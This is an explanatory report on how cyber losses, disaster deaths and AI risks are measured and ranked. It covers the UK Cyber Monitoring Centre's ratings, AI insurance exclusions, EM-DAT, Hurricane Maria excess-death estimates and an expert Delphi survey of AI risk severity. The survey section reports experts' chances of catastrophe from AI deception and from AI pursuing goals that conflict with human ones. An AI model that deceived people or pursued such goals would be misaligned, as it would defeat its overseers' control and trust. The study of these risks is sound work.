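Category 3 covers losses between £1 billion and £5 billion that affect more than 2,700 organisations. Category 5, the top category, requires a loss above £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organisations, according to IT Brew (2025). Those two numbers of organisations are about 0.1 and 5 per cent of the UK's roughly 2.7 million registered businesses. A loss of £6 billion spread over 3,000 organisations would therefore not reach Category 5.

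The second number doesn't measure how the losses are distributed, because a corner shop that loses £1,000 and a carmaker that loses £1 billion each add one to the affected population.

#### The two ratings of 2025

| | M&S and Co-op | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated UK loss | £270 million to £440 million | £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) |
| Spread | Two retailers, with effects on suppliers, franchisees and service providers | More than 5,000 organisations |
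| Main source of loss | Lost sales | Lost production at the company and its suppliers |

The retail attacks took place in April 2025. Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts* reports that customers' daily spending at M&S fell by 22 per cent, with online sales falling almost to zero and shop sales falling by 15 per cent. Co-op's daily spending fell by 11 per cent over the first 30 days. ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare* explains that the CMC adjusted the lost sales for costs the retailers had saved and stock they could still sell, much as a business interruption insurer would.

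The CMC treated the two attacks as one event, partly because the same group claimed responsibility for both, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. It left out an attack on Harrods at about the same time because it had too little information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* praises the CMC for explaining these decisions, which can change an event's category. For example, ten £200 million attacks by one group would reach the financial level for Category 3 if counted as one event, though none would come close on its own.

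An assessor could also question whose losses belong in the total. If someone who couldn't buy a shirt from M&S bought one from Next, Next gained the sale that M&S lost. The CMC's definition counts losses to the affected organisations without deducting competitors' gains. Yet the CMC excludes fines partly because they often only move money from one organisation to another.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC, 2025) had to forecast much of Jaguar Land Rover's (JLR) loss because it published its estimate in October, using information up to the 17th. JLR had stopped production for about five weeks, losing output of nearly 5,000 vehicles a week. The CMC put the cost to JLR's UK manufacturing at £108 million a week in lost profit and fixed costs. It assumed that production would recover steadily from 8 October to early January, and that for the next three months JLR could produce 20 per cent more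 than before the attack.

On those assumptions, the five-week halt cost JLR about £540 million. If output recovered from almost nothing, the recovery cost about £680 million more, not counting any lost production that JLR later made up. Every extra week of recovery would add about £54 million to the loss at JLR alone. An assessor who stopped counting when production restarted would miss more than half of the company's manufacturing loss. Even a count that ran to early January would miss the production JLR made up later.

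The estimate covers only UK operations, so it excludes JLR's foreign factories, suppliers and dealerships. It also puts no price on the harm to workers, although the CMC reports that some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff.

In its 2024 trial run, the CMC found that the most talked-about attacks were not always the most expensive for the UK, Computer Weekly reported. One attack that made headlines around the world was the 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit, which exposed the personal data of around 64 million people.

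Neither of the CMC's 2025 ratings concerned the failure of an AI system. Computer Weekly's 2026 article *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* discusses a possible Category 5 attack by the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon and a US version of the scale planned for 2027, but no AI incident. The scale could rate one without any change, because it measures the loss regardless of the technology involved. If a faulty AI accounting tool cost 150,000 small firms £5,000 each, enough organisations would be affected for Category 5, but the total loss of £750 million would be far too low.

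### Excluding AI and insuring it

Many older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default. Insurers have begun to exclude such harm. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower version applies only to personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

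Under exclusions this broad, it makes little difference whether the loss would have happened without AI. Suppose an architect uses a chatbot to check a calculation, the chatbot repeats the architect's own mistake, and a balcony collapses. The architect would have made the same mistake without AI, so the chatbot's net harm is zero. An insurer with an absolute exclusion could still refuse the whole claim because the architect used AI. The OECD's definition of an incident is similarly broad, but in an insurance exclusion, a broad definition of AI harm reduces the customer's payout.

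Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model performs worse than it did at the start. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose answers fall from 95 per cent correct to 85 per cent.

In that example the baseline is the chatbot's own earlier performance. Mistakes per 1,000 answers rise from 50 to 150, and the policy might cover losses from the extra 100. A chatbot that had been 85 per cent correct from the start would make the same 150 mistakes without triggering a payment. This baseline makes sense for an insurer, which sets its price after testing the model, but it is little help in judging which chatbot is more dangerous. One advantage over the competitor clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks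 is that another company's bad chatbot can't lower the standard.

#### One failure, many policyholders

Insurers worry most about the same model failing many customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but could not afford an AI provider's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

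Expected losses don't reveal this danger. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million only about once in 600 years. If the customers all depend on one model and lose money together, each customer's risk and the insurer's expected loss stay the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 1,000.

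The closest published UK scenario concerns cloud computing rather than an AI model. In July 2026 the CMC and the insurer Parametrix (2026) reported that more than 60 per cent of UK companies depend on cloud services for critical functions. CIR Magazine's *Cloud outage could cost UK firms £1bn, report warns* gives estimates that a 24-hour failure at a group of Amazon data centres would cost UK organisations about £1 billion in direct revenue if it happened in Dublin and £650 million if it happened in Northern Virginia.

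The figures for a Dublin outage and the JLR attack measure different losses, so they don't show that the outage would do half as much damage. The outage figure is lost revenue and excludes effects on suppliers, whereas the JLR figure is mostly lost profit and fixed costs, and includes suppliers. If the firms affected by the outage saved 40 per cent of the lost revenue by buying fewer goods, their loss would be £600 million. It could be smaller still, because customers might place some of the missing orders the next day. Insurers would pay even less, because cyber policies often exclude the first 8 to 12 hours of an interruption.

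### Harm that no insurer pays for

Insured loss is the amount that insurance policies pay, so it depends on who bought insurance. M&S received £100 million from its insurers after the 2025 attack. JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was attacked. M&S would therefore rank above JLR by cyber insurance payouts to each company, even though the CMC estimates that the JLR attack cost the UK at least four times as much as both retail attacks combined.

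The figures also leave out people without insurance. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a family its savings, and neither the family nor the chatbot's developer has a policy that covers it, the insured loss is zero. An AI exclusion in a company's policy would have the same effect on a family that could previously have claimed against that company. Insured losses from AI would fall just as victims became less likely to be paid.

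Liability insurance losses also exclude harm that claimants can't prove in court. If a court awarded nothing in Harm A because no patient could prove that the chatbot caused their illness, the developer's insurer would pay nothing, even though, at £10,000 per illness, the absolute loss was £10 million and the net loss £1 million. Swiss Re's study of self-driving cars could use liability claims to measure harm because injured road users know which car hit them and routinely claim, but few people harmed by a chatbot are in that position.

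Even when insurers pay, the amount can distort comparisons between victims. Compensation for an injury usually includes lost earnings, so an insurer can pay far more for a surgeon's broken wrist than for the same injury to a retired cleaner. Grief, humiliation and the loss of a private conversation have no market price, and a policy may pay nothing for them.

The CMC acknowledges this limit of financial measures. In 2024 it gave a middling grade to a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the CMC's grading committee, nevertheless called it one of the UK's most damaging recent cyberattacks because of its effects on people. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

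## How disaster statistics count the dead and affected

Delays in medical care, like the one at King's College Hospital, also kill people after hurricanes and earthquakes. An official who counts only deaths from drowning and collapsed buildings will miss these. A statistician can include them by comparing all deaths in the period with the number expected without the disaster, but the toll then depends on the expected number. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official count was 64, while estimates based on expected deaths ranged from about 900 to more than 4,600.

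### What qualifies as a disaster

The Emergency Events Database, or EM-DAT, lists more than 26,000 disasters since 1900. The Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED), at the University of Louvain in Belgium, compiles it from news agencies, UN bodies, insurers and relief organisations. EM-DAT (2023) defines a disaster as an event that overwhelms local capacity, much like the UN definition that the OECD adapted for AI. In practice, admission mostly depends on fixed numbers. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event needs at least one of the following:

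- ten people dead or missing
- 100 people affected, injured or homeless
- a declared emergency or a call for international assistance

CRED also requires two separate sources, as Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues explain in *EM-DAT* (2025). It excludes war, terrorism and pandemics but includes industrial and transport accidents.

Fixed minimums can exclude disasters that are severe for a small community. Radix's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* imagines a village of 90 people in which lightning kills nine. The strike doesn't qualify for EM-DAT if the survivors manage with help from nearby, but a bus crash that kills ten people in a city of 10 million does. Fifty such strikes would kill 450 people without adding any deaths to EM-DAT. DesInventar, a UN-backed database built from national records, has practically no minimum, according to GFDRR's *Disaster records*. But it relies on voluntary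 contributions, so its coverage varies greatly between countries and years.

#### Who is affected

"Affected" is the least precise of EM-DAT's categories. Sources often report houses or rough magnitudes instead of people, and EM-DAT's *Human Impact Variables* sets out how CRED's staff convert them:

- They enter "thousands affected" as 2,000 and "hundreds of injured" as 200.
- If a source gives a range, they take the average.
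- If a source gives only the number of damaged houses, they multiply it by five in developing countries and by three in industrialised ones.

The last rule can determine whether an event is in the database. A flood that damages 20 houses and kills nobody is counted as affecting 100 people in a developing country, so it qualifies. In an industrialised country, the same flood is counted as affecting 60 people and doesn't qualify unless the government declares an emergency. Without a declaration, it would have to damage 34 houses to qualify. Under the first rule, a storm that affected 9,000 people could be recorded as affecting 2,000.

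The definition of "affected" also varies between databases. In EM-DAT, affected people are those who need immediate assistance. DesInventar uses the term for people who suffer indirect effects, such as the loss of public services or work, and counts direct victims separately. A storm that cuts power to a million people for a day but leaves nobody in need of immediate assistance could be recorded as affecting a million people in DesInventar and none in EM-DAT.

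#### What the database misses

CRED takes its figures from its sources without correcting for differences in method. EM-DAT's *General Issues* gives the example of a heatwave that strikes two neighbouring countries that count heat deaths differently. The database then shows a difference between the countries that may come entirely from how they count.

Disaster statistics often omit deaths that a disaster causes indirectly. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* acknowledges that the database does not capture deaths from drought and often omits deaths from disease after a flood, which sometimes outnumber the drownings. Seven countries, including Japan, India and France, account for about a third of the 275 heatwaves EM-DAT recorded between 2000 and 2024, while heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa often go unrecorded. About four fifths of all entries lack data on economic damage.

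The number of recorded disasters has risen steeply since the 1960s, largely because reporting has improved, so CRED advises researchers to leave out the years before 2000 when they look for trends. Delforge and colleagues suggest that AI could help identify disasters and extract figures from reports, but warn that it could amplify existing biases.

### Deaths per 100,000 people

In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted the Sendai Framework, a 15-year plan for reducing disaster losses. Three of its targets correct for the size of a country's population or economy:

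- **Target A:** deaths and missing people per 100,000 population.
- **Target B:** people directly affected per 100,000 population. The indicators cover people who were injured or fell ill, whose homes were damaged or destroyed, or whose livelihoods were disrupted.
- **Target C:** direct economic loss as a share of gross domestic product.

Under the first two targets, governments aim for a lower average rate in 2020–2030 than in the baseline decade, 2005–2015. A country can therefore make progress through population growth alone. If disasters kill 600 people a year while the population grows from 50 million to 60 million, the rate falls from 1.2 to 1.0 per 100,000.

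Dividing by population makes countries of different sizes easier to compare, but the whole population is a crude measure of exposure. If a cyclone kills 500 of the 100,000 people on a stretch of coast, it kills one in 200 of the people in its path. In a country of 100 million people, the national rate is only one in 200,000.

Gaps in the counts also distort the rates calculated from them. Governments report their progress through a UN system that uses disaster databases as inputs, according to In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*. Puerto Rico had about 3.3 million inhabitants when Hurricane Maria struck, so the official count of 64 deaths gives a rate of 1.9 per 100,000, while an estimate of 2,975 gives 89.

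### Three death tolls for Hurricane Maria

The count of 64 came from death certificates. In May 2018, *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018), a Harvard-led study, used a household survey to estimate 4,645 deaths. Three months later, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* put the figure at 2,975. Puerto Rico's government had commissioned that study and adopted its result as the official toll.

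| | Official count | Harvard survey | George Washington University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 64 | 4,645 | 2,975 |
| Method | Individual certification of each death as hurricane-related | Interviews with 3,299 households | All registered deaths minus a statistical prediction |
| Period | Deaths certified by December 2017 | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | September 2017 to February 2018 |
| Baseline | None | Death rate in the same months of 2016 | 13,633 expected deaths, predicted from records for 2010–2017 |
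| 95% range | None | 793 to 8,498 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

#### Certifying deaths one by one

Puerto Rico's forensic institute had to confirm every hurricane death. Someone had to bring the body to San Juan, or a medical examiner had to travel to see it, on an island with damaged roads and little electricity.

George Washington University attributes the low count mainly to a narrow convention that covered deaths from causes such as flying debris, floods and collapsing buildings. US federal guidance also includes deaths from the loss of necessary medical care, such as the death of a patient whose breathing machine stopped in a power cut. But most doctors had no training in certifying disaster deaths, and some were reluctant to attribute deaths to the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or might expose them to lawsuits.

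#### Asking a sample of households

Kishore and colleagues used a household survey instead of death certificates. Early in 2018, interviewers asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had lived there in 2017 and who had died. The households had 9,522 members, of whom 18 died before the hurricane and 38 died in the 102 days after it. The later deaths are equivalent to 14.3 per 1,000 people per year, 62 per cent above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Applying the difference between the two rates to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 additional deaths.

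The range is wide because the estimate depends on only 38 deaths. Each represents about 320 deaths on the island, so if the interviewers had found five fewer, the estimate would have been about 3,050. The survey also missed people who had lived alone and died, because nobody was left in their households to interview. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740, with a range of 1,506 to 9,889. The survey is strong evidence that 64 was far too low, but only weak evidence that more than 4,000 people died.

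#### Subtracting the expected deaths

By the time of the George Washington University study, researchers could use the island's full death register. The calculation has six steps:

1. **Choose the place and period.** The study covers all of Puerto Rico for six months from 1 September. That is 19 days before Maria's landfall, so it includes any deaths from Hurricane Irma, which struck two weeks earlier.
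2. **Count every death, whatever the cause.** There were 16,608.
3. **Estimate the usual death rates.** The researchers fitted a model to monthly records from July 2010 to August 2017. It allowed for age, sex, season, long-term trends and the level of development in each municipality.
4. **Multiply those rates by the number of people at risk.** This gave 13,633 expected deaths.
5. **Subtract.** 16,608 − 13,633 = 2,975 excess deaths.
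6. **Estimate the uncertainty.** The 95 per cent range is 2,658 to 3,290.

This is the net harm H − H₀, measured in deaths. As in the imagined chatbot trial, the total doesn't identify the victims. Carlos Santos-Burgoa, who led the study, told Time that 64 and 3,000 were "two different indicators". Families may need a finding about their own relative's death, because it can qualify them for disaster aid. A health department planning for the next hurricane needs the total, including the patients who died when their treatment stopped.

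#### People who left the island

The fourth step caused the most trouble, because Puerto Rico's population fell by about 8 per cent between September and February. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the 16,608 deaths represent a larger excess than they would have if the population had stayed the same.

*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, reports the result with and without the departures. The middle row below is an additional calculation.

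| Assumption about people who left | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| They were still on the island | 15,417 | 1,191 (836 to 1,544) |
| They left, and would have died at the average rate | 14,286 | 2,322 |
| They left, as in the study's preferred model | 13,633 | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |

Lowering the expected number by 12 per cent multiplied the excess by two and a half. The two published ranges don't overlap, because each covers only the statistical error under one assumption about the population, not the chance that the assumption is wrong.

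The preferred model also has a weakness. It removes about 241,000 people and 1,784 expected deaths, which implies, as *Derivation of Rate Ratios* points out, that those who left would have died at a rate 65 per cent higher than those who stayed. That is surprising, since the Harvard survey found that people who left their households and didn't return had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for the rest. The comparison is imperfect because about half of all those who left their homes moved within Puerto Rico. If the people who left the island were healthier than average, the excess would be below the 2,322 in the middle row.

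Other researchers have made smaller corrections. Econbrowser's *A Time Series Approach to Estimating Excess Mortality Rates in Puerto Rico* (2018) put excess deaths up to March 2018 at 1,926 without adjusting for population and 2,251 with the adjustment. In *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) compared the period from 13 September to 31 March with the same dates a year earlier and found 1,650 more deaths. Applying the earlier period's death rate, as they report it, to the smaller population gives about 2,180 excess deaths. They also cite a review which concluded that the toll by early spring may have been 3,000 to 3,500 after accounting for displacement. The figure of 1,191 is almost certainly too low, because it was calculated as if people who had left were still there, but estimates of how far to raise it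 differ.

People who left Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria could also have died because of it, for example after losing contact with their doctors. Their deaths would be missing from Puerto Rico's register, so a total for the island would not cover all of its people. *Mortality of Puerto Ricans in the USA post Hurricane Maria* (2022) therefore looks for excess deaths among Puerto Ricans on the mainland.

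#### How long to keep counting

The George Washington University total more than doubled between the end of October and the end of February.

| Deaths from September 2017 to the end of | Observed | Expected | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 5,921 | 4,650 | 1,271 |
| December 2017 | 11,375 | 9,277 | 2,098 |
| February 2018 | 16,608 | 13,633 | 2,975 |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* estimated 1,085 deaths from preliminary data up to October, fairly close to the 1,271 in the first row. The Harvard survey covered deaths up to December, and its range easily includes the 2,098 in the second row.

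Researchers also disagreed about how long the hurricane continued to cause deaths. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, found a large excess in September and October but much weaker evidence of one in November and December. They estimated 910 excess deaths, with a range of 440 to 1,390. George Washington University found that most groups had returned to their usual risk of death by February, but men over 65 and people in the poorest municipalities had not, so even a six-month count was too short for them.

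Counting deaths over a longer period can also lower the total. Some victims of a disaster were already so ill that they would have died within months, so fewer people than expected die later on. This effect is called mortality displacement. If a heatwave causes 1,000 excess deaths in July and deaths from August to December are 400 below the expected number, the excess by the end of the year is only 600. According to Weather Underground, estimates of the effect range from 6 to 71 per cent of the deaths in a heatwave. It judged the effect minimal after Hurricane Maria because people of all ages had died.

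### A trend line for Germany

The World Health Organization (WHO) had to revise its estimate of Germany's excess deaths during the Covid pandemic by more than a third, even though the country registers practically every death and its population did not shrink in that period.

In May 2022 the WHO estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Its statisticians had predicted the expected number of deaths by extending a flexible curve fitted to earlier years. Deaths in Germany had risen in 2018, during a severe flu season, and fallen in 2019. The curve continued that fall into 2020 and 2021, which made the expected number too low. After other researchers objected, the WHO used a straight line for Germany and the estimate dropped to 122,000. The same change raised Sweden's estimate by almost a fifth.

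A simplified calculation reproduces the problem. Germany recorded about 925,000, 911,000, 932,000, 955,000 and 940,000 deaths in the years 2015 to 2019, and 2.01 million in 2020 and 2021 combined.

| Baseline for 2020 and 2021 | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line through 2015–2019 | 1,917,000 | 93,000 |
| The average of 2015–2019 | 1,865,000 | 145,000 |
| The fall from 2018 to 2019, continued each year | 1,835,000 | 175,000 |

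The highest and lowest expected numbers of deaths differ by only 4 per cent, but the lowest gives an excess nearly twice as large as the highest does. The excess is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in the expected number causes a large error in the excess. The average is a poor choice for an ageing country, where deaths tend to rise each year even without a pandemic. A line through five points is better, but a single bad flu season can still tilt it.

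The revision also changed how Germany compared with its neighbours. The first estimate put Germany at 116 excess deaths a year per 100,000 people, above the UK's 109, and the second lowered Germany's figure to 73. Commentators had used the first figure to criticise Germany's pandemic policy, but part of that figure came from the curve used to estimate expected deaths.

### Past disasters at today's values

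Excess deaths compare a disaster with the same period without it. Loss normalisation instead compares disasters from different periods, by estimating what an old one would cost if it struck today's population and property. The usual formula is:

normalised loss = original loss × change in prices × change in wealth per person × change in population

Suppose a storm did $100 million of damage in 1950. Since then, prices have risen tenfold, wealth per person has tripled after inflation, and the population of that coast has quadrupled. Multiplying the damage by all three increases gives a normalised loss of $12 billion, so the storm ranks above one that did $8 billion of damage last year. Adjusted for inflation alone, the loss would be $1 billion, and the 1950 storm would rank far below last year's.

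Jessica Weinkle and colleagues applied this method in 2018 to hurricanes that had struck the US mainland since 1900. The hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 did roughly $100 million of damage, or about $1.5 billion after inflation, which ranks low among inflation-adjusted losses. Because the area is now much richer and more crowded, the hurricane's normalised loss was about $236 billion, the highest of all and twice the $117 billion for Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

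#### What normalisation removes

Weinkle and colleagues found no significant trend in normalised losses. They argued that this was consistent with the record of hurricanes reaching the US coast, which showed no significant increase in number or strength. On this view, losses have grown because there is more property to damage.

Critics object that the formula adjusts for the amount of property but not for how easily a storm destroys it. If stronger buildings would halve the damage from the 1950 storm today, its normalised loss should be $6 billion, less than the loss from last year's storm. Overstating old losses in this way could hide a real increase in the danger from hurricanes. In 2019, Aslak Grinsted and colleagues instead divided each storm's damage by the density of wealth in its path to estimate an area of total destruction. They found that the most damaging storms had become more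 frequent. Roger Pielke Jr., one of Weinkle's co-authors, has challenged the loss data behind such findings.

Normalised losses could show no trend even if hurricanes had become stronger, because stronger buildings could offset the extra damage. Researchers can check whether hurricanes have changed by looking at wind speeds and storm surges, which don't depend on what people have built.

Normalisation helps an insurer estimate what a repeat of the 1926 hurricane would cost, but it is a poor guide to how much people suffered in 1926, since most of the $236 billion represents buildings that did not yet exist.

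### What these calculations need

An excess-death estimate requires a register that records nearly every death, or at least a constant share of them. Suppose a country normally has 10,000 deaths in a season and registers 60 per cent. A flood raises the number to 11,000 but also closes register offices, so clerks record only half. Registered deaths fall from 6,000 to 5,500, a drop of 500, although actual deaths rose by 1,000. Puerto Rico came closer to this problem than the precise totals suggest, because its register offices lost power and the average delay in registering a death rose from 12 days to 17. An estimate made too early would have missed some deaths.

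The researcher also needs a stable earlier period, which a country in a long crisis may not have. *A method for small-area estimation of population mortality* lists three ways to construct a baseline: assume that the epidemics and displacement linked to the crisis never happened, use conditions from before the crisis, or use those of a comparable region that escaped it. *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018* calculates the death toll under likely, best-case and worst-case scenarios for a Somalia without the crisis. The best case assumes no measles, and the worst case assumes as much measles as actually occurred. Publishing all three results shows readers how much the toll depends on the assumptions, which a single statistical range, like the one for Puerto Rico, does not show.

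Deaths from a small disaster can't be distinguished from the normal variation between years. If Maria had killed only the 64 people in the official count, it would have raised deaths over the six months by about 0.5 per cent, far too little for the model to detect. Investigating each death is the better method for an event of that size.

Finally, the event needs a date. A hurricane has a day of landfall, but a drought may have no precise start or end, so CRED can leave those dates blank. The longer such a harm goes unnoticed, the more of it becomes part of the baseline. If a drought has already raised annual deaths from 10,000 to 10,500 before anyone recognises it, a researcher may take 10,500 as normal and, when deaths reach 11,000, calculate an excess of 500 a year instead of 1,000.

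## How experts and databases rank AI risks by severity

Ranking AI risks against one another requires comparing different kinds of harm, such as a death, a leaked medical record and a rigged election. Disaster statisticians can avoid such comparisons by reporting deaths and financial losses separately. Researchers who rank AI risks often use a scale of a few named levels, with examples of each level for every type of harm. One such scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A database uses it to rate past incidents, and a panel of experts has used it to rate possible harms up to 2030.

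### Five levels for many kinds of harm

The scale's categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, separated tangible harm, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They built a but-for test into their definition of AI harm and left severity to a future version.

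In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) added the levels and used a language model to apply them to the AI Incident Database. The model first summarises the reports of an incident and lists the harms. It then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Mylius does not describe any step where the model checks what would have happened without the AI, so the ratings measure absolute harm.

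The table lists some of the examples, or anchors, in the version that MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later gave its expert panel.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
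| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
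| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy | Global collapse of democracy |

The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers originally set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testers said it was too low. They left the gap because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer.

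The levels for physical harm are very wide. A crash that kills 100 people and a war that kills 900,000 are both rated severe. Injuries without deaths are rated minor at most, however many people are hurt. If nobody died, the 1,000 illnesses in Harm A, the 300 overdoses in Harm B and the 1,000 injuries in Harm C would all get the same physical rating, which is lower than the rating for a single death.

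MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates incidents in 13 categories. Ten come from CSET's work, and the tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An incident can have several ratings. For example, a 2015 entry about harm to children has a 3 for malicious content but a 1 for physical harm.

The model's ratings are rough. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20 per cent of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. In the financial category, an error of one point can mean a 100-fold difference in financial harm. MIT now reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

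MIT also warns that the tracker does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Suppose a scam takes $5,000 from each of 20 million people. Each loss is negligible when rated separately, but the total of $100 billion is catastrophic.

### What the experts expected by 2030

The expert panel rated totals over several years instead of single incidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

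The study covered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures specific to AI.
- **Pragmatic mitigations:** organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

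| Risk | Average severity, business as usual (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% range) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | No more than 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |
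| Competitive dynamics, such as a race to release models | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; centralisation of power; environmental harm (12 per cent); and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 stayed at or above 5 per cent.

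These probabilities can't be added because one disaster could belong to several categories. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the chance for the most likely risk, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure.

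#### Average severity and the worst case

The experts thought AI with conflicting goals was more likely to cause a catastrophe than false information, but only false information is among the top five risks by average severity. The average combines severity with probability and treats each step on the severity scale as an equal increase in harm. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 50 people, while another has a 40 per cent chance of killing 2 million and otherwise does negligible harm. The first has an average severity of 3 and the second 2.6, although the second has an expected death toll of 800,000.

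The probabilities are also averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them considerably. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and one puts it at 75 per cent, the average is 12 per cent. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel disagreed most about the extremes.

The study acknowledges that specialists in a risk may be more worried about it than other people, and that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but they defined catastrophe more strictly, with one requiring 800 million deaths. The study's figures are therefore better evidence of how specialists rank the risks than of how likely a catastrophe is.

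#### Catastrophe without a single death

MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A loss of $100 billion therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies, and the anchors imply a dollar value for each death. This rule works only if the levels are comparable in severity across types of harm, and Mylius had not claimed that they were in the original scale. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

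The financial threshold may partly explain why inequality and unemployment remained above 10 per cent. One expert calculated that the loss would be catastrophic if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, and added that this could happen even in a flourishing economy. The calculation includes the engineers' lost pay but not what other people gain from cheaper software. In another comment, losses of $20 billion a year counted as catastrophic, presumably because they add up to $100 billion in five years.

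The survey left unclear whether experts should subtract harm that would have happened anyway. One expert asked whether it meant "absolute harm" or a contrast with a "non-AI status quo". The expert's example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that they miss out on transplants and may die waiting. An expensive blood test would be more accurate, but many of those patients might have no insurance to pay for it. The formula causes deaths compared with universal blood tests, but it might cause fewer or none compared with what those patients would actually receive.

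### How the scenario changes the order

Each scenario is a baseline, because it specifies the policies that experts assume when they judge a risk. Under business as usual, competitive dynamics ties for the highest average severity, and its 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe is well above that of false information. With pragmatic mitigations, its chance of catastrophe falls to 7 per cent, which is lower than the chances for environmental harm and inequality.

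A government that wants to know where action would help most could rank the risks by the difference between the scenarios. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would come first, each falling by about 10 percentage points. A government preparing for the harm that remains would use the second scenario alone, which would put environmental harm near the top. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, though, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities.

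Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because they worried that a specific budget would influence the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result. For example, one expert might have pictured voluntary safety tests while another pictured an international treaty. The study also didn't ask which measures would work.

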